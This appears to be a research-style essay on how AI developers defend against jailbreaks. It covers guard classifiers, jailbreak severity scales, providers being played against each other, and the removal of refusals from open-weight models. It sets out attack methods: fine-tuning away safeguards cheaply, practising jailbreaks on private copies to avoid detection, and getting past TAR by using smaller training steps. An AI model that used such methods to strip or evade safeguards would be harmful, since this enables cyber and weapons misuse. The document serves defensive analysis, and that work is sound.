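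While Anthropic trained its new guard, it reviewed the evidence with the government and Amazon. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Anthropic could not have reopened the model to everyone before the controls ended, so the 19 days of suspension don't show how long the repair took.

#### Rating the next jailbreak

The dispute lasted so long partly because no accepted standard existed for rating a jailbreak. Anthropic responded with a draft scale, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Anthropic would score each cyber jailbreak on four points:

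- how far it takes attackers beyond the tools they already have
- how many kinds of attack it helps with
- how little effort it takes to turn the jailbreak into a working attack
- how easily attackers can obtain it

The scores combine into a level from 0 to 4, with each level several times more serious than the last. A jailbreak that gives attackers no new ability is at level 0, whatever its other scores. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a software flaw that became public in December 2021. If a jailbroken model had found the flaw before any other tool could, the jailbreak would have been serious. The same jailbreak would be at level 0 today, because every scanner can detect Log4Shell.

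The June jailbreak would presumably also start at level 0 if other models could do everything in Amazon's report. But reviewers can raise a rating for other reasons, and Anthropic wrote the scale after a dispute in which it argued for low severity. CNAS proposes similar criteria but would have US government agencies reproduce each jailbreak, test it on other companies' models and rate it. That would give developers less control over the ratings, but it might delay repairs if developers waited for an official decision.

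Anthropic has since said that it found no evidence of a jailbreak of critical severity, the top level of its scale, for the later Fable 5.1. The statement does not rule out less serious jailbreaks.

#### Making a guard less strict

A developer can also use the last move to correct a guard that blocks too much. In August 2026, Anthropic rewrote the constitution of Fable 5's biology guard to describe harmless uses in detail, consulted experts and retrained the guard. In the company's tests, the new guard sent about 85% fewer biology questions to a weaker model.

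The guard still blocks much professional research, including virology and drug development. Anthropic says the new guard still generally catches harmful and ambiguous requests, but it doesn't report how the change affected the attack success rate.

Being able to make changes later can thus affect what a developer does at launch. Anthropic knew that blocking almost all biology would frustrate users, but chose this over delaying the whole model by weeks or months. If it couldn't have changed the guard later, it would have had to either refuse most biologists permanently or take a greater risk from the first day.

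### What the developers have won

Between 2022 and 2026, defenders were most successful at making attacks slower and more expensive. In 2023, people could find a universal jailbreak on a public website and use it for free. By 2025, an AISI expert needed more than seven hours to jailbreak one well-defended model. By July 2026, FAR.AI could not find a universal jailbreak for two leading models using a method that had worked on another model for about $58. These tests used different methods, so they don't form a single trend, but they show that strong defences greatly increase the effort an attack requires.

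Developers also often stop a particular attack, as Anthropic did with the technique in Amazon's report. But iGuRu.gr's account of a researcher whose reported jailbreak still worked in November suggests that some repairs fail or don't last.

It is much harder to tell whether total harm has stayed below an acceptable limit. AISI and FAR.AI measured how hard it is to get a harmful answer, not how many attackers succeeded or what they did afterwards. A small number of known incidents could mean that the safeguards work, that few people have tried to cause serious harm, or that nobody noticed the successful attempts. Developers have not won in the strictest sense, because AISI's testers kept finding universal jailbreaks.

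#### Other reasons for the rising cost

Developers' preparation before launch may have done more to make attacks harder than their ability to repair models afterwards. In the month before Fable 5's launch, Anthropic doubled the number of people working on its safeguards, and it trained the guards on attacks generated in advance. These steps could have made the model harder to break on its first day without any repairs. The two causes are difficult to separate because developers use attacks on older models to train the guards for new ones. Timm and colleagues attribute the strongest defences to more than a year of repeated testing and improvement. Anthropic introduced its new guards with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, and OpenAI added several layers of defence to ChatGPT Agent that July.

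Broader refusals also explain part of the improvement, most clearly for Fable 5's biology guard. They can't explain all of it, since *Constitutional Classifiers++* combined strong resistance to jailbreaks with very few refusals. Greater capability is a less likely explanation, because AISI found little connection between capability and robustness.

Fewer reported jailbreaks could also mean that attackers have moved from the best-defended models to easier ones. This can't explain the results of AISI and FAR.AI, because their testers kept attacking the models they had chosen. But it could make a developer's safeguards look stronger in its own records than they are.

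### Attackers who switch to another provider

An attacker who needs a harmful answer can choose the model that is cheapest to break. By FAR.AI's figures, that model is Grok 4.5, at $58. If Anthropic doubled the cost of breaking Fable 5, the attacker would still pay $58. If Grok's developer matched the strongest models' safeguards, the attacker would switch to Gemini 3.1 Pro and pay $278. The price would rise above $14,000 only after both weaker models' developers improved their safeguards.

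Switching to another company's model hides an attacker's earlier failures. If one company blocks 50 requests and closes the account, the next company sees a new customer with no record. An attacker could also divide the work, giving harmless-looking parts to the most capable model and the parts it refuses to a weaker one.

In biology, FAR.AI's random search found no universal jailbreak for any of the four models, so switching among them would not have helped an attacker who used that method. The result shows that several companies can protect the same domain at once. It doesn't cover adaptive attacks or other providers.

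An attacker who switches models may also lose capability. Someone who wanted Fable 5 for the advanced hacking skills it shares with Mythos 5 could not get the same help from Opus 4.8, which was far worse at exploiting the Firefox flaws. Repairs to the most capable model can therefore keep attackers from using abilities that no other available model has. But suspending Fable 5 probably did little to prevent the misuse in Amazon's report because, if Anthropic's tests were right, an attacker could get the same results from many models that stayed online.

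This protection weakens as other developers catch up. AISI notes that the cost of building a model with a given ability has fallen quickly, which makes it increasingly hard to ensure that every model with that ability has good safeguards. Strong safeguards on the first such models can still delay widespread misuse, giving governments and companies time to strengthen their defences. For hacking, that means finding and fixing software flaws before attackers can exploit them with a less protected model.

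## Released weights and frozen copies

An attacker who finds every hosted model too hard to break can download a model and run it privately. Once a developer has published a model's weights, a repair changes only the copies whose owners install it, and an attacker has no reason to install it. The premise about reach therefore fails for the attackers the repair is meant to stop.

Z.ai, a Chinese company also known as Zhipu AI, launched its GLM-5.3 model on 14 August 2026. Vonk reports in *Open weights, no brakes* (2026) that the company says it held back the weights for two more weeks to finish evaluating and strengthening the model's safety. Those two weeks were its last chance to change the model for everyone. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Z.ai acknowledged that it would be unable to control how people modified or used the model once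 the weights were public.

### How release reverses the order

The developer of a released model commits once, and attackers can respond for as long as anyone keeps a copy. Write L(a, d) for the success rate of attack a against the released model d, and A(t) for the set of attacks known at time t. The highest success rate available to an attacker is:

max over a in A(t) of L(a, d)

The set A(t) grows as people discover new attacks, and the old ones keep working because the model does not change. The maximum over A(t) can therefore never fall. In facial recognition, the trainer takes the minimum over a growing set of training methods, so a photograph the trainer already has can never become better protected.

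Suppose the best attack known on the day of release works 5% of the time. Six months later, someone finds one that works 40% of the time, and a year after release, someone finds another that works 90% of the time. The developer of a hosted model could repair it after each discovery. For a downloaded copy that nobody repairs, the success rate of the best known attack rises from 5% to 40% to 90% and never falls below that.

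A developer who has released a model's weights cannot change the copies other people already have. A user who has posted an altered photograph has the same problem, although in that case the user is the attacker, while the developer is the defender.

| | Altered photograph | Released model |
|---|---|---|
| Who commits | The user, by posting the photograph | The developer, by publishing the weights |
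| Who moves last | The company that copied it | Anyone who downloaded them |
| What the last mover can wait for | A better recogniser | A better attack |
| What a later improvement protects | Photographs posted afterwards | Versions released afterwards |

Releasing a safer version of a model does not delete the old one, just as improving Fawkes did not protect photographs people had already posted. An attacker can keep using the old version and ignore the new one, unless the new one has additional abilities the attacker wants. In that case, its safeguards can still matter.

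Old photographs and old models lose their usefulness at different rates. Faces change slowly, so a photograph stays useful to a trainer for years, but a model may become less useful for hacking as companies fix the software flaws it can find. Thinking Machines, a US company that publishes open-weight models, argues in *A Safe Path to Open Weights* that a model too risky to release today may become less risky as the world's defences improve. This is less likely for weapons risks, because software updates do not make knowledge of how to build a weapon obsolete.

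### What a holder of the weights can do

Users of a hosted model can only send it requests, but anyone who has the weights can run the model without the guards, which are separate programs on the provider's servers. They can also change the weights to remove the refusals, and test as many attacks as their hardware allows without anyone keeping a record. The provider's other measures no longer apply either. Newsroom America's *Anthropic Warns Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Poses Cyberattack Risk* (2026) notes that Anthropic can close the account of someone who misuses its hosted models, but nobody can revoke access to a downloaded one.

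In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) tested how well GLM-5.3's refusals held up. They tried three techniques 50 times each, in simulated settings where the model could attack a computer system. According to Vonk's account, the model complied 64% of the time when given a cover story, 92% of the time with a technique that needs more control over a model than Anthropic gives its customers, and every time after the team altered the weights.

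Altering the weights took about 2,200 hours of computing on specialised chips and cost roughly $4,400. Anthropic estimates that an experienced team could do it for about $1,200. The altered model refused 2% to 12% of clearly harmful requests, down from more than 90%, and did no worse on science questions. Other people put altered versions of GLM-5.3 online within days of its release.

FAR.AI estimates that finding one universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 by random search would cost more than $14,000, if one exists. Anthropic could then block it. In contrast, someone can permanently remove most of a released model's refusals for $1,200. Only the person who alters the model has to pay, since others can download the altered copy. If 1,000 people download a model that cost $4,400 to alter, the cost is $4.40 per person.

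The attacker still has to run the model. GLM-5.3 is too large for a laptop and needs data-centre hardware, which people can rent. Smaller models are much easier to handle. WYSU's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026) quotes the head of an AI security company, who says that altering a model used to take a senior specialist and now takes an internet connection and a $400 laptop. One automated tool can alter a model in a few minutes.

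Anthropic sells access to closed models and competes with Z.ai, so it has a commercial interest in showing that open models are unsafe. But others have reached the same conclusion about refusals. The University of Waterloo's *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models* reports that researchers led by the university and FAR.AI could alter all 21 popular open-weight models they studied to get past their safeguards. Thinking Machines, which has an interest in open models, also says that developers cannot treat refusals as a lasting safeguard once the weights are public.

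Thinking Machines therefore trained versions of its own models, Inkling and Inkling-Small, to comply with harmful requests, and measured what they could do in hacking and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. These versions did not give attackers anything beyond what existing open models already provided, so the company released the models' weights. This reasoning depends on what other developers have released. If each developer adds only a little to what is already available, the total can still grow.

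### How far released models are behind

Removing a model's safeguards is dangerous only if the model can do something dangerous. The most capable models are still closed, but open models are only months behind. In an analysis of hacking skills, AISI found that GLM-5.2, an open model released in June 2026, was four to seven months behind the leading closed models, compared with six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, judged GLM-5.2's hacking skills similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released in February. It also found that GLM-5.2's safeguards allowed the model to help develop exploits, so an attacker might not need to remove them.

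GLM-5.3 followed in August. In Anthropic's tests, it built a complete exploit for a known browser flaw in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 of 410 for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had judged too dangerous to release publicly that spring. CAISI found a wider gap on the same benchmark, scoring GLM-5.3 at 61.1% and the best US model at 100%. The figures differ because CAISI counted the best of three attempts and gave partial credit, while Anthropic counted only complete exploits.

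If the gap stays at four to seven months, a developer that keeps attackers from using a hosted model's new hacking ability delays them by about that long, until they can get a similar ability from a released model whose refusals they can remove. Repairing the hosted model is still worthwhile because companies can use the delay to fix their software. After that, further repairs do less to prevent this kind of misuse.

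Blanco (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, reports an argument by Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter *Interconnects*. By 6 October, more than a month after Z.ai released the weights, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3, and Lambert considers this a reason to doubt the case for banning open models. The lack of attributed attacks is some evidence against an immediate disaster, but victims often cannot tell which model an attacker used, and the developer has no records of what people do with downloaded copies. Five or six weeks is also a short time to plan, carry out and trace an attack.

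Evidence of misuse is firmer for sexual abuse images of children. Casper (2025) says in *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models* that people who make these images prefer open models because they can run them offline on their own devices, where moderators have few chances to intervene.

Open models also help defenders. Axios reports that Hugging Face, a website for downloading AI models, used GLM-5.2 to investigate a break-in after safeguards on leading US models blocked its requests for help. The provider also can't withdraw a user's private copy, raise its price or quietly change it. Defenders get these benefits because the developer no longer controls the copy, which is also why the developer can't repair it.

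### Altered models on public websites

Many people never need to alter a model because others have already done it. Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* that Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models labelled as having had their safeguards removed in July 2026. WYSU reports that the number of models altered by one popular method was about 600 in 2024 and more than 6,000 in May 2026. Casper counted about 7,000 in November 2025 using different search terms, so the figures don't show whether the total grew between then and July 2026. They also don't show how many people use each model, which may range from none to thousands.

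Hugging Face can remove a model from its site, and its policy forbids models designed to gain unauthorised access or write malicious code. In early October 2026 it took down an altered version of GLM-5.3 whose name advertised it for offensive hacking. A month later, the person who had uploaded it still had another altered GLM-5.3 on the site, with a claimed refusal rate of 7.5% on harmful requests. Other people's models marketed for attacks also remained. The company did not answer Stokel-Walker's questions about why it had removed only one of them.

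The difficulty comes partly from the policy itself, because a model without refusals is not necessarily designed for crime. Security researchers use such models to study attacks, and the police may use them to simulate terrorist plots. The site has to judge a model's purpose from its name and description, both of which an uploader can change.

Removing an altered model from the site does not delete the copies people have already downloaded, and anyone with the original weights can make the same alteration again. The developer of one popular tool for removing refusals told NPR that he was working to keep it available if sites such as Hugging Face took altered models down. He argues that otherwise only the powerful would have unrestricted models.

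Taking down altered models can still make misuse less convenient. Alan Woodward, a security expert at the University of Surrey, accepts that determined criminals could remove the safeguards themselves, but distinguishes this from offering altered models to everyone. Most phishers in the study by Apruzzese and colleagues used simple tricks, and people like them may not bother to look beyond the first website, though a takedown would hardly affect a skilled group planning a serious attack.

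### Practising on a released model

A released model can also help someone attack a hosted one. The attacker develops jailbreaks on a private copy, keeps the most promising and tries only those on the hosted model. Researchers say an attack transfers if it also works on a model it wasn't made for. Thinking Machines cites a 2023 paper by Zou and colleagues on automatically generated attacks that transfer.

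Practicing on a private copy helps an attacker avoid detection even if few of the resulting jailbreaks work on the hosted model. Suppose one in 1,000 untested jailbreaks works on the hosted model, and each attempt has a 1% chance of alerting the provider. An attacker who makes 1,000 attempts will almost certainly be detected. If practice raises the success rate to one in 50, the attacker needs about 50 attempts on average and has about a 60% chance (0.99^50) of making that many without alerting the provider.

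Evidence from 2025 and 2026 suggests that whether an attack carries over depends heavily on the hosted model's defences. In April 2025, the CERT Coordination Center warned of two jailbreaks that worked on several companies' services. In FAR.AI's tests, many of the expert's jailbreaks were universal on both Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but none were on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. While training GPT-Red, OpenAI found that an attack that worked on one defending model often failed on others. None of these tests measured how many attacks developed on a released model worked on a hosted one.

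Fasano and colleagues report that the attacks that worked on GLM-5.3 did not succeed against Claude models with safeguards. But only one of the three techniques, the cover story, tested whether the attacks transfer, and Claude refused it. A customer could not have used the other two, because one needs a kind of control that Anthropic doesn't offer and the other needs the weights. A persistent attacker would also develop far more than three techniques.

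Guards make practice less useful because attackers have no copy of them. A jailbreak that overcomes GLM-5.3's refusals may never have been tested against anything like Anthropic's classifiers, which Anthropic can retrain between the practice and the attack. But attackers can also use an altered model to write jailbreaks, automating their search as OpenAI does with GPT-Red, though with a less capable model and usually far less computing power.

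### Copies that someone could update but doesn't

Some copies stay the same even though somebody could change them. The table shows who has that power.

| Copy | Who can change the weights | Who can add or remove a guard |
|---|---|---|
| Dated version on the developer's servers | The developer | The developer |
| Model in a phone or machine | The manufacturer, while the device still receives updates | The manufacturer, or an owner with full control of the device |
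| Released model that a company runs for its customers | The company | The company |
| Released model on an attacker's computer | The attacker | The attacker |
| Stolen weights | The thief | The thief |

Developers of hosted models often keep dated versions available because business customers who have tested their software with one version don't want the model's behaviour to change overnight, even for the better. But refusal training added to a newer version does not protect the old one. If a developer releases a more robust model in January but keeps its predecessor until December, attackers can exploit the older model's weaker refusals for another eleven months. The developer can end this by retiring the old version, which it cannot do with released weights. Keeping old versions also lets a developer undo a faulty update, as OpenAI did when it went back to an earlier GPT-4o.

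A model inside a phone, a car or a factory machine usually depends on the manufacturer for updates. The device may be offline, its owner may postpone the update, or the manufacturer may have stopped supporting it. Other equipment already has this problem. SecureWorld's *Alert* quotes a security vendor saying that networked cameras, door controls and building systems have "sparse patching schedules" and that their owners often don't know what equipment they have. The vendor sells security for such devices and gives no figures, so this is weak evidence of how long updates take. Models that fit in a phone are small, which limits what an attacker can gain from them.

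Companies and individuals also run released models on their own servers, and eWeek's *Z.ai's GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI* points out that they then have to do the logging, monitoring and testing that a provider would otherwise do. In January 2026, Vicens reported in *Open-source AI models vulnerable to criminal misuse, researchers warn* that the security companies SentinelOne and Censys had found thousands of servers running open models outside the controls of the major AI platforms, and hundreds of cases in which someone had removed the safeguards. Criminals can take over these servers and use the models for spam or phishing. The attacker then doesn't have to pay for the hardware, and any investigation leads first to the server's owner.

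Some of these operators weaken a model's safeguards without meaning to. Organisations often train a released model further on their own material, such as medical or legal documents, and this tends to make it refuse fewer harmful requests. *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (2026) proposes a repair that copies the part of the original weights that governs refusal into the changed model, with no further training. This could help a hospital, for example, but the hospital would first have to notice that its model refuses fewer harmful requests.

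Someone who steals a model's weights will never accept the developer's repairs. The thief gets everything a public release would provide, including the chance to practice attacks privately on a model that may be identical to the hosted one. If the two are identical, an attack that works on the stolen copy will probably also get past the hosted model's refusals until the developer changes them. The thief may choose not to share the weights, in which case fewer people could misuse them than after a public release. But the stolen model may also be more capable than any whose weights developers have chosen to release.

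### A new guard for old weights

A developer can protect an old hosted version without changing its weights by putting a newly trained guard in front of it. The customer keeps the version that works with its software, and the developer can still respond to each new attack. One guard can protect several versions, so the developer doesn't have to repeat refusal training for each one.

The old weights still make a difference when an attack gets past the guard. Suppose the guard stops 95% of attacks. The old version refuses 60% of those that get through, and a newer version refuses 95%. If the guard and the model fail independently, the attack success rates are:

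- old version: 5% × 40% = 2%
- newer version: 5% × 5% = 0.25%

Without the guard, 40% of attacks on the old version would succeed. The guard reduces that rate a great deal, but attacks still succeed eight times as often as on the newer version. In practice, the two layers may fail on the same attacks, which would raise both success rates.

Companies that run released models can use guards too. OpenAI has published gpt-oss-safeguard, a set of classifiers fine-tuned from its open gpt-oss models to check content against a written policy. A bank could put such a guard in front of GLM-5.3 and update it whenever it learns of a new jailbreak. As the defender, the bank would then have the last move against its own customers, even though Z.ai has lost it. Attackers can download the published guard and practise on it, so the bank would do better to retrain it privately.

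Whoever controls the server can remove the guard, so it offers no protection when the attacker owns the server. The bank's customers can't remove it, but a dishonest employee with enough access or a criminal who takes over the server could. Anthropic, by contrast, decides who can use its model without certain guards, and the journalists Baptista and Chen report that it offers Mythos only to vetted organisations. It can offer both Mythos and Fable 5 because neither group of customers has the weights.

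Providers can also let customers train a model further without giving them the weights. Thinking Machines, which sells such a service called Tinker, says this approach gives people most of the benefits of openness while letting the provider monitor use, keep safeguards in place and revoke access. The company acknowledges that customers who can train the model could misuse it more seriously than those who can only send it requests.

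### When most copies have the fix

Ordinary software has a similar problem. When developers publish a fix for a flaw in software that runs websites, each site stays exposed until its operator installs the fix. An operator who can't install it right away can limit access to the site in the meantime, just as a company can suspend a hosted model.

Many software flaws never lead to widespread attacks, so a delay between publishing a fix and installing it doesn't always do great harm. Website operators also have an incentive to install the fix that is missing for released models, because the operators are themselves the victims of an attack.

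Suppose there are 10,000 copies of a model, and an attack works 50% of the time on a copy without the repair and 1% of the time on a copy with it. If the owners of 98% of the copies install the repair, the average attack success rate across all copies falls from 50% to:

0.98 × 1% + 0.02 × 50% = 1.98%

The average risk is now about a twenty-fifth of what it was, which is the right measure for an attacker who picks a copy at random. An attacker who can choose will use one of the 200 unrepaired copies and still succeed 50% of the time. Repairing 199 of those 200 copies would not change that.

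The value of the 98% depends on whom the attack harms. If an attacker plants instructions in an email to make an AI agent leak its user's files, each repaired copy protects its own user, as a repaired website protects its visitors. But an attacker who wants a model's help to build a weapon needs only one unrepaired copy, and anyone who has downloaded the weights can keep one.

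## Protecting a model that cannot be changed

Once a developer has published a model's weights, attackers can use the best method anyone ever discovers, and the developer cannot respond by changing the model. But before release, the developer can try to limit what attackers gain from moving last. It can train the model so that its safeguards are hard to remove, keep dangerous knowledge out of the model, or check that the model would add little danger even without safeguards. After release, other people can still strengthen the software, laboratories and banks that an attacker would have to get past.

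### Training a model to resist retraining

Attackers often remove a model's safeguards by retraining it on examples of the behaviour they want. Each step adjusts the weights slightly, and a handful of steps can undo ordinary refusal training. In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) describe TAR, a method designed to withstand hundreds of steps. They used it mainly to keep a model from regaining knowledge related to weapons and hacking.

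TAR starts by suppressing that knowledge. It changes the weights so that the numbers the model computes internally for dangerous text look random. The developer then rehearses the attack:

1. It copies the model and retrains the copy on dangerous text for 64 steps, as an attacker might.
2. It works out which change to the weights would leave the retrained copy more uncertain about dangerous text.
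3. It makes that change to the original model, together with a change that preserves the model's performance on harmless text.
4. It repeats the process 750 times, with different simulated attacks.

Training happens on two levels, because the attacker's training runs inside each step of the developer's. If θ stands for the weights, the developer of a model with suppressed biology knowledge looks for the θ that minimises:

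4 × (average over attacks of H(attack(θ))) + K(θ)

Here attack(θ) is the weights after a simulated attack. H is low if the attacked model is still uncertain about dangerous text, and K is low if the unattacked model handles harmless text well. The factor of 4 sets how much resistance counts compared with ordinary performance. A player who has to commit first should predict the reply to each possible choice, and TAR does this for a sample of replies.

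The team tested TAR on Llama-3-8B, an open model with 8 billion weights, using multiple-choice questions on expert knowledge related to weapons and hacking. Random guessing would get 25% right. The last column averages the results of up to 26 retraining attacks, most of them 500 steps long.

| Subject | Without TAR | With TAR, before retraining | With TAR, after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 70.5% | 28.1% | 35.2% |
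| Chemistry | 47.8% | 28.4% | 27.1% |
| Hacking | 46.4% | 23.6% | 28.6% |

With each of the four other methods in the comparison, the biology score rose above 61% after retraining. But TAR also lowered the model's scores on unrelated subjects by an average of 10.6 percentage points. It was much less effective at preserving refusals. After retraining, jailbreaks succeeded 64% of the time against a model with TAR, compared with 73% against one with ordinary refusal training.

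### Running the same attack again

In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) repeated three of the original attacks on the published TAR model for biology. They ran each attack five times, changing only the random seed, which determines things like the order of the training texts. In the original tests, two of these attacks had failed completely and the third had raised the score to about 45%. In the repeated tests, each attack's best run raised the score above 60%, close to that of a model without TAR.

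An attacker with a private copy can repeat an attack as often as the hardware allows. If one run in five succeeds, ten runs give about an 89% chance of at least one success. TAR minimises the average over many attacks, and Tamirisa and colleagues report that average. It is therefore a poor measure of what an attacker can achieve by keeping only the best result. Qi and colleagues also point out that most of the attacks in the original tests were the same method with different settings.

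They then investigated why some runs failed. TAR seems to make the first few steps of retraining unstable, so the weights change too much at once and the model breaks. An attacker can avoid this by starting with smaller steps, as is common in ordinary training. With that change, the attack worked reliably. Tamirisa and colleagues had already rejected an earlier version of their objective because it only disrupted the attacker's first steps, so the final version may have kept some of that weakness.

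The suppressed knowledge also came back when Qi and colleagues retrained the model on biology text that TAR was supposed to leave alone. That text did not contain the dangerous knowledge, so the model must still have had it. RepNoise, an older method, pushes a model's internal response to harmful text towards random noise. Qi and colleagues found that retraining a RepNoise model on 100 harmless examples also restored much of its willingness to answer harmful questions.

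Qi and colleagues don't dismiss such safeguards, which they compare to safes. Testers may certify that a safe can withstand an expert with common tools for 15 minutes. A developer could likewise state which kinds of retraining a model withstands and for how long. Unlike a burglar, however, someone with a downloaded model doesn't have to worry about being caught if the work takes longer.

Later work has made the tests stricter and some defences steadier. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), which details the Waterloo and FAR.AI finding, tested 21 open models against nine kinds of tampering, with 40 trials of each kind per model to find the most effective settings. For every model, at least one attack raised the harmfulness score above 0.74 on a scale from 0 to 1 while lowering the model's score on a test of general ability by no more than a tenth. Five of the 21 were versions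 of one Llama model with special defences, including TAR. The paper also cites a review which found that developers often report that such defences resist thousands of steps of retraining, while outside testers found that the best resist several hundred.

The main advantage of BECON, one of the newest defences, is that its results vary less. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) compares it with RepNoise in two tests where RepNoise had at first looked better, repeating each attack with three random seeds. In one test, the harmfulness score after the attack ranged from 16 to 44 with RepNoise and from 25 to 27 with BECON. In the other, it ranged from 10 to 46 with RepNoise and from 33 to 34 with BECON. The averages in the second test were almost equal, but an attacker would keep the most harmful of the three models, and that model was less harmful with BECON.

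Attackers may not need to retrain the model. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* argues that resistance to retraining is an incomplete test, because people who run a model themselves can change its prompts or the numbers it computes internally, using far fewer resources. A developer would have to anticipate all these methods before release, along with any that people invent later.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of training

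A safeguard that only hides knowledge can fail when someone finds a new way to uncover it. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tried to keep the knowledge out from the beginning by filtering the text a model learns from. They chose biology that could help someone build a weapon and filtered in two stages:

1. A program searches each document for terms from a list. About 92% of the documents contain fewer than two of them and stay in the collection.
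2. A small classifier reads the remaining documents and removes those that seem to be about the forbidden topics.

The classifier used less than 1% of the computing needed to train the model. The team trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights. For the strictest version, they removed every document with two or more listed terms, without using the classifier. For a milder version, they used the classifier in the last phase of training, which let them keep about half of the documents the list had flagged.

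Filtering had no visible effect on the models' other abilities. On questions about the forbidden topics that required a model to judge each answer without seeing the alternatives, the filtered models did about as well as guessing. The team then retrained them for 10,000 steps on 300 million tokens (short pieces of text) of scientific writing about those topics. The filtered models still resisted this retraining, and the team estimated that they withstood more than ten times as much of it as models with safeguards added afterwards.

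They also passed the test that TAR and RepNoise had failed. When O'Brien and colleagues retrained them on ordinary encyclopedia articles, their scores on dangerous biology did not change. The same retraining quickly undid circuit breaking, a method that scrambles how a finished model processes harmful text.

Filtering has a different weakness, which is that a model can still use a fact it never learned if someone puts it in the prompt. The team wrote 1,000 biology questions and, with each one, gave the models a research abstract containing the answer. The filtered models answered well but models with circuit breaking did not, so the two methods protect against different attacks. No combination withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the text.

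O'Brien and colleagues note that a model adds little by repeating a passage to someone who could find and read it themselves. This argument is fair for single facts but weaker for a model that could compare fifty papers or explain why an experiment had failed. The multiple-choice tests did not measure that kind of help.

The team also tried teaching the models false biology, using rewritten versions of the dangerous papers. This worked no better than filtering alone, and the false documents often raised a filtered model's score on the dangerous questions. The team suspects the model learned enough about the subject from these documents to guess better.

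Nobody has shown that filtering works as well at the size of the leading models. A larger model might reconstruct missing knowledge from related material that the filter kept. In July 2026, Thinking Machines still described the removal of dangerous specialist knowledge as an open research question. Filtering is also poorly suited to preventing hacking, because a model that understands software well enough to repair it has much of the knowledge needed to attack it.

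### What a cost barrier is worth

A developer that can't stop attackers from restoring a dangerous ability can try to make doing so expensive. An essay on the EA Forum, *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, estimates that the 10,000 steps of retraining in the *Deep Ignorance* experiments cost about $200. The filtered models withstood those steps, so breaking them would cost more than that, but nobody knows how much more.

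The essay argues that even a perfect safeguard has a limited value. Nobody would pay more to remove it than to train a similar model without it, and training keeps getting cheaper. Better hardware lowers the cost about 1.4-fold a year, and better hardware and algorithms together lower it about 4.2-fold. Suppose a developer wants breaking the safeguard to cost at least $10,000 for the next three years. The cost today would then have to be:

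- with better hardware only: $10,000 × 1.4³ ≈ $27,000
- with better algorithms as well: $10,000 × 4.2³ ≈ $741,000

The first is about 140 times and the second about 3,700 times the $200 that the filtered models are known to withstand.

Larger models might be harder to break. The essay suggests the formula C = C₀ × (N/N₀)^k, where C₀ is the cost of breaking a model with N₀ weights, C is the cost for one with N weights, and k describes how fast the cost grows. If breaking a model with 7 billion weights costs $200, breaking one 100 times as large would cost $2,000 at k = 0.5, $20,000 at k = 1, and $200,000 at k = 1.5. The essay reports no known published measurement of k for any safeguard. Larger models learn from fewer examples, which is a reason to expect k to be low.

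A $10,000 barrier would also do little to stop a group that can already pay for a laboratory. It would do more to stop people with little money, and a few years of delay could be valuable if others used them to build defences. The essay similarly concludes that such safeguards are most useful for delaying misuse, but that the delay will probably be too short. AI companies spend far more on making training cheaper than anyone spends on making safeguards last.

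### Testing the worst version before release

A developer can also assume that attackers will remove every safeguard and ask how dangerous the model would then be. OpenAI did this in August 2025 before it published gpt-oss. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company tried to make the model as dangerous as it could in biology and hacking. It trained the model with web browsing on tasks related to creating biological threats, and as a coding agent on contest problems in which players break into a system to find hidden text.

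The resulting versions did worse than o3, a hosted OpenAI model that was itself below what the company calls "High" capability. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) also asks whether the release would significantly advance what open models can do in biology. On most of the tests, another open model already scored about as well. Both results contributed to the decision to publish, though Wallace and colleagues allow that gpt-oss might add slightly to the biological abilities of open models.

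OpenAI had better training tools than nearly any attacker, so its test covered attacks that few outsiders could have carried out at the time. The method also doesn't depend on any safeguard surviving.

Thinking Machines used the same approach for its first open model. *Inkling* (2026) introduced the model, which has 975 billion weights, far more than the models in the experiments on TAR and filtering. Thinking Machines trained versions that complied with harmful requests and also gave four outside organisations early access. FAR.AI looked for dangerous abilities in hacking and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Apollo Research looked for signs that the model might deceive or sabotage its users. Scale AI and Handshake AI tested for other kinds of misuse and for harm to vulnerable people.

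Thinking Machines considered whether Inkling's dangerous abilities exceeded those of existing open models. It considered staying within that limit necessary but not sufficient, because a model that is no more capable may still be easier to use or adapt, or may accept images and sound that other models don't. The company therefore considered these features too.

Developers who use this test choose both the models they compare with and the result that would stop a release. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* objects that this lets the standard shift without outside oversight. It notes that the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar ability within weeks of one such decision and published no comparable tests. The next developer can then include those models among the existing ones it compares with.

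### Today's comparison and later attacks

A test before release measures what attackers could do with the methods known at the time, but the weights will still be available after people find better methods. Comparing the model with existing ones helps only partly, because a later method may work better on some models than on others.

Suppose an older open model completes 30% of a set of dangerous tasks after the best known retraining, and a new one completes 32%. The developer decides that the two-point difference is small enough and publishes the weights. A year later, someone finds a better retraining method that raises the older model to 40% and the new one to 60%. Attackers can now complete 20 percentage points more of the tasks than they could without the release, even though the original test was accurate.

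This could happen if the new model had abilities that nobody knew how to bring out. Hossain and colleagues needed 40 trials per attack to find good settings, which suggests that a single attempt to produce the worst case can easily fall short. New tools, such as search or the ability to run programs, can also make an old model more useful without changing its weights.

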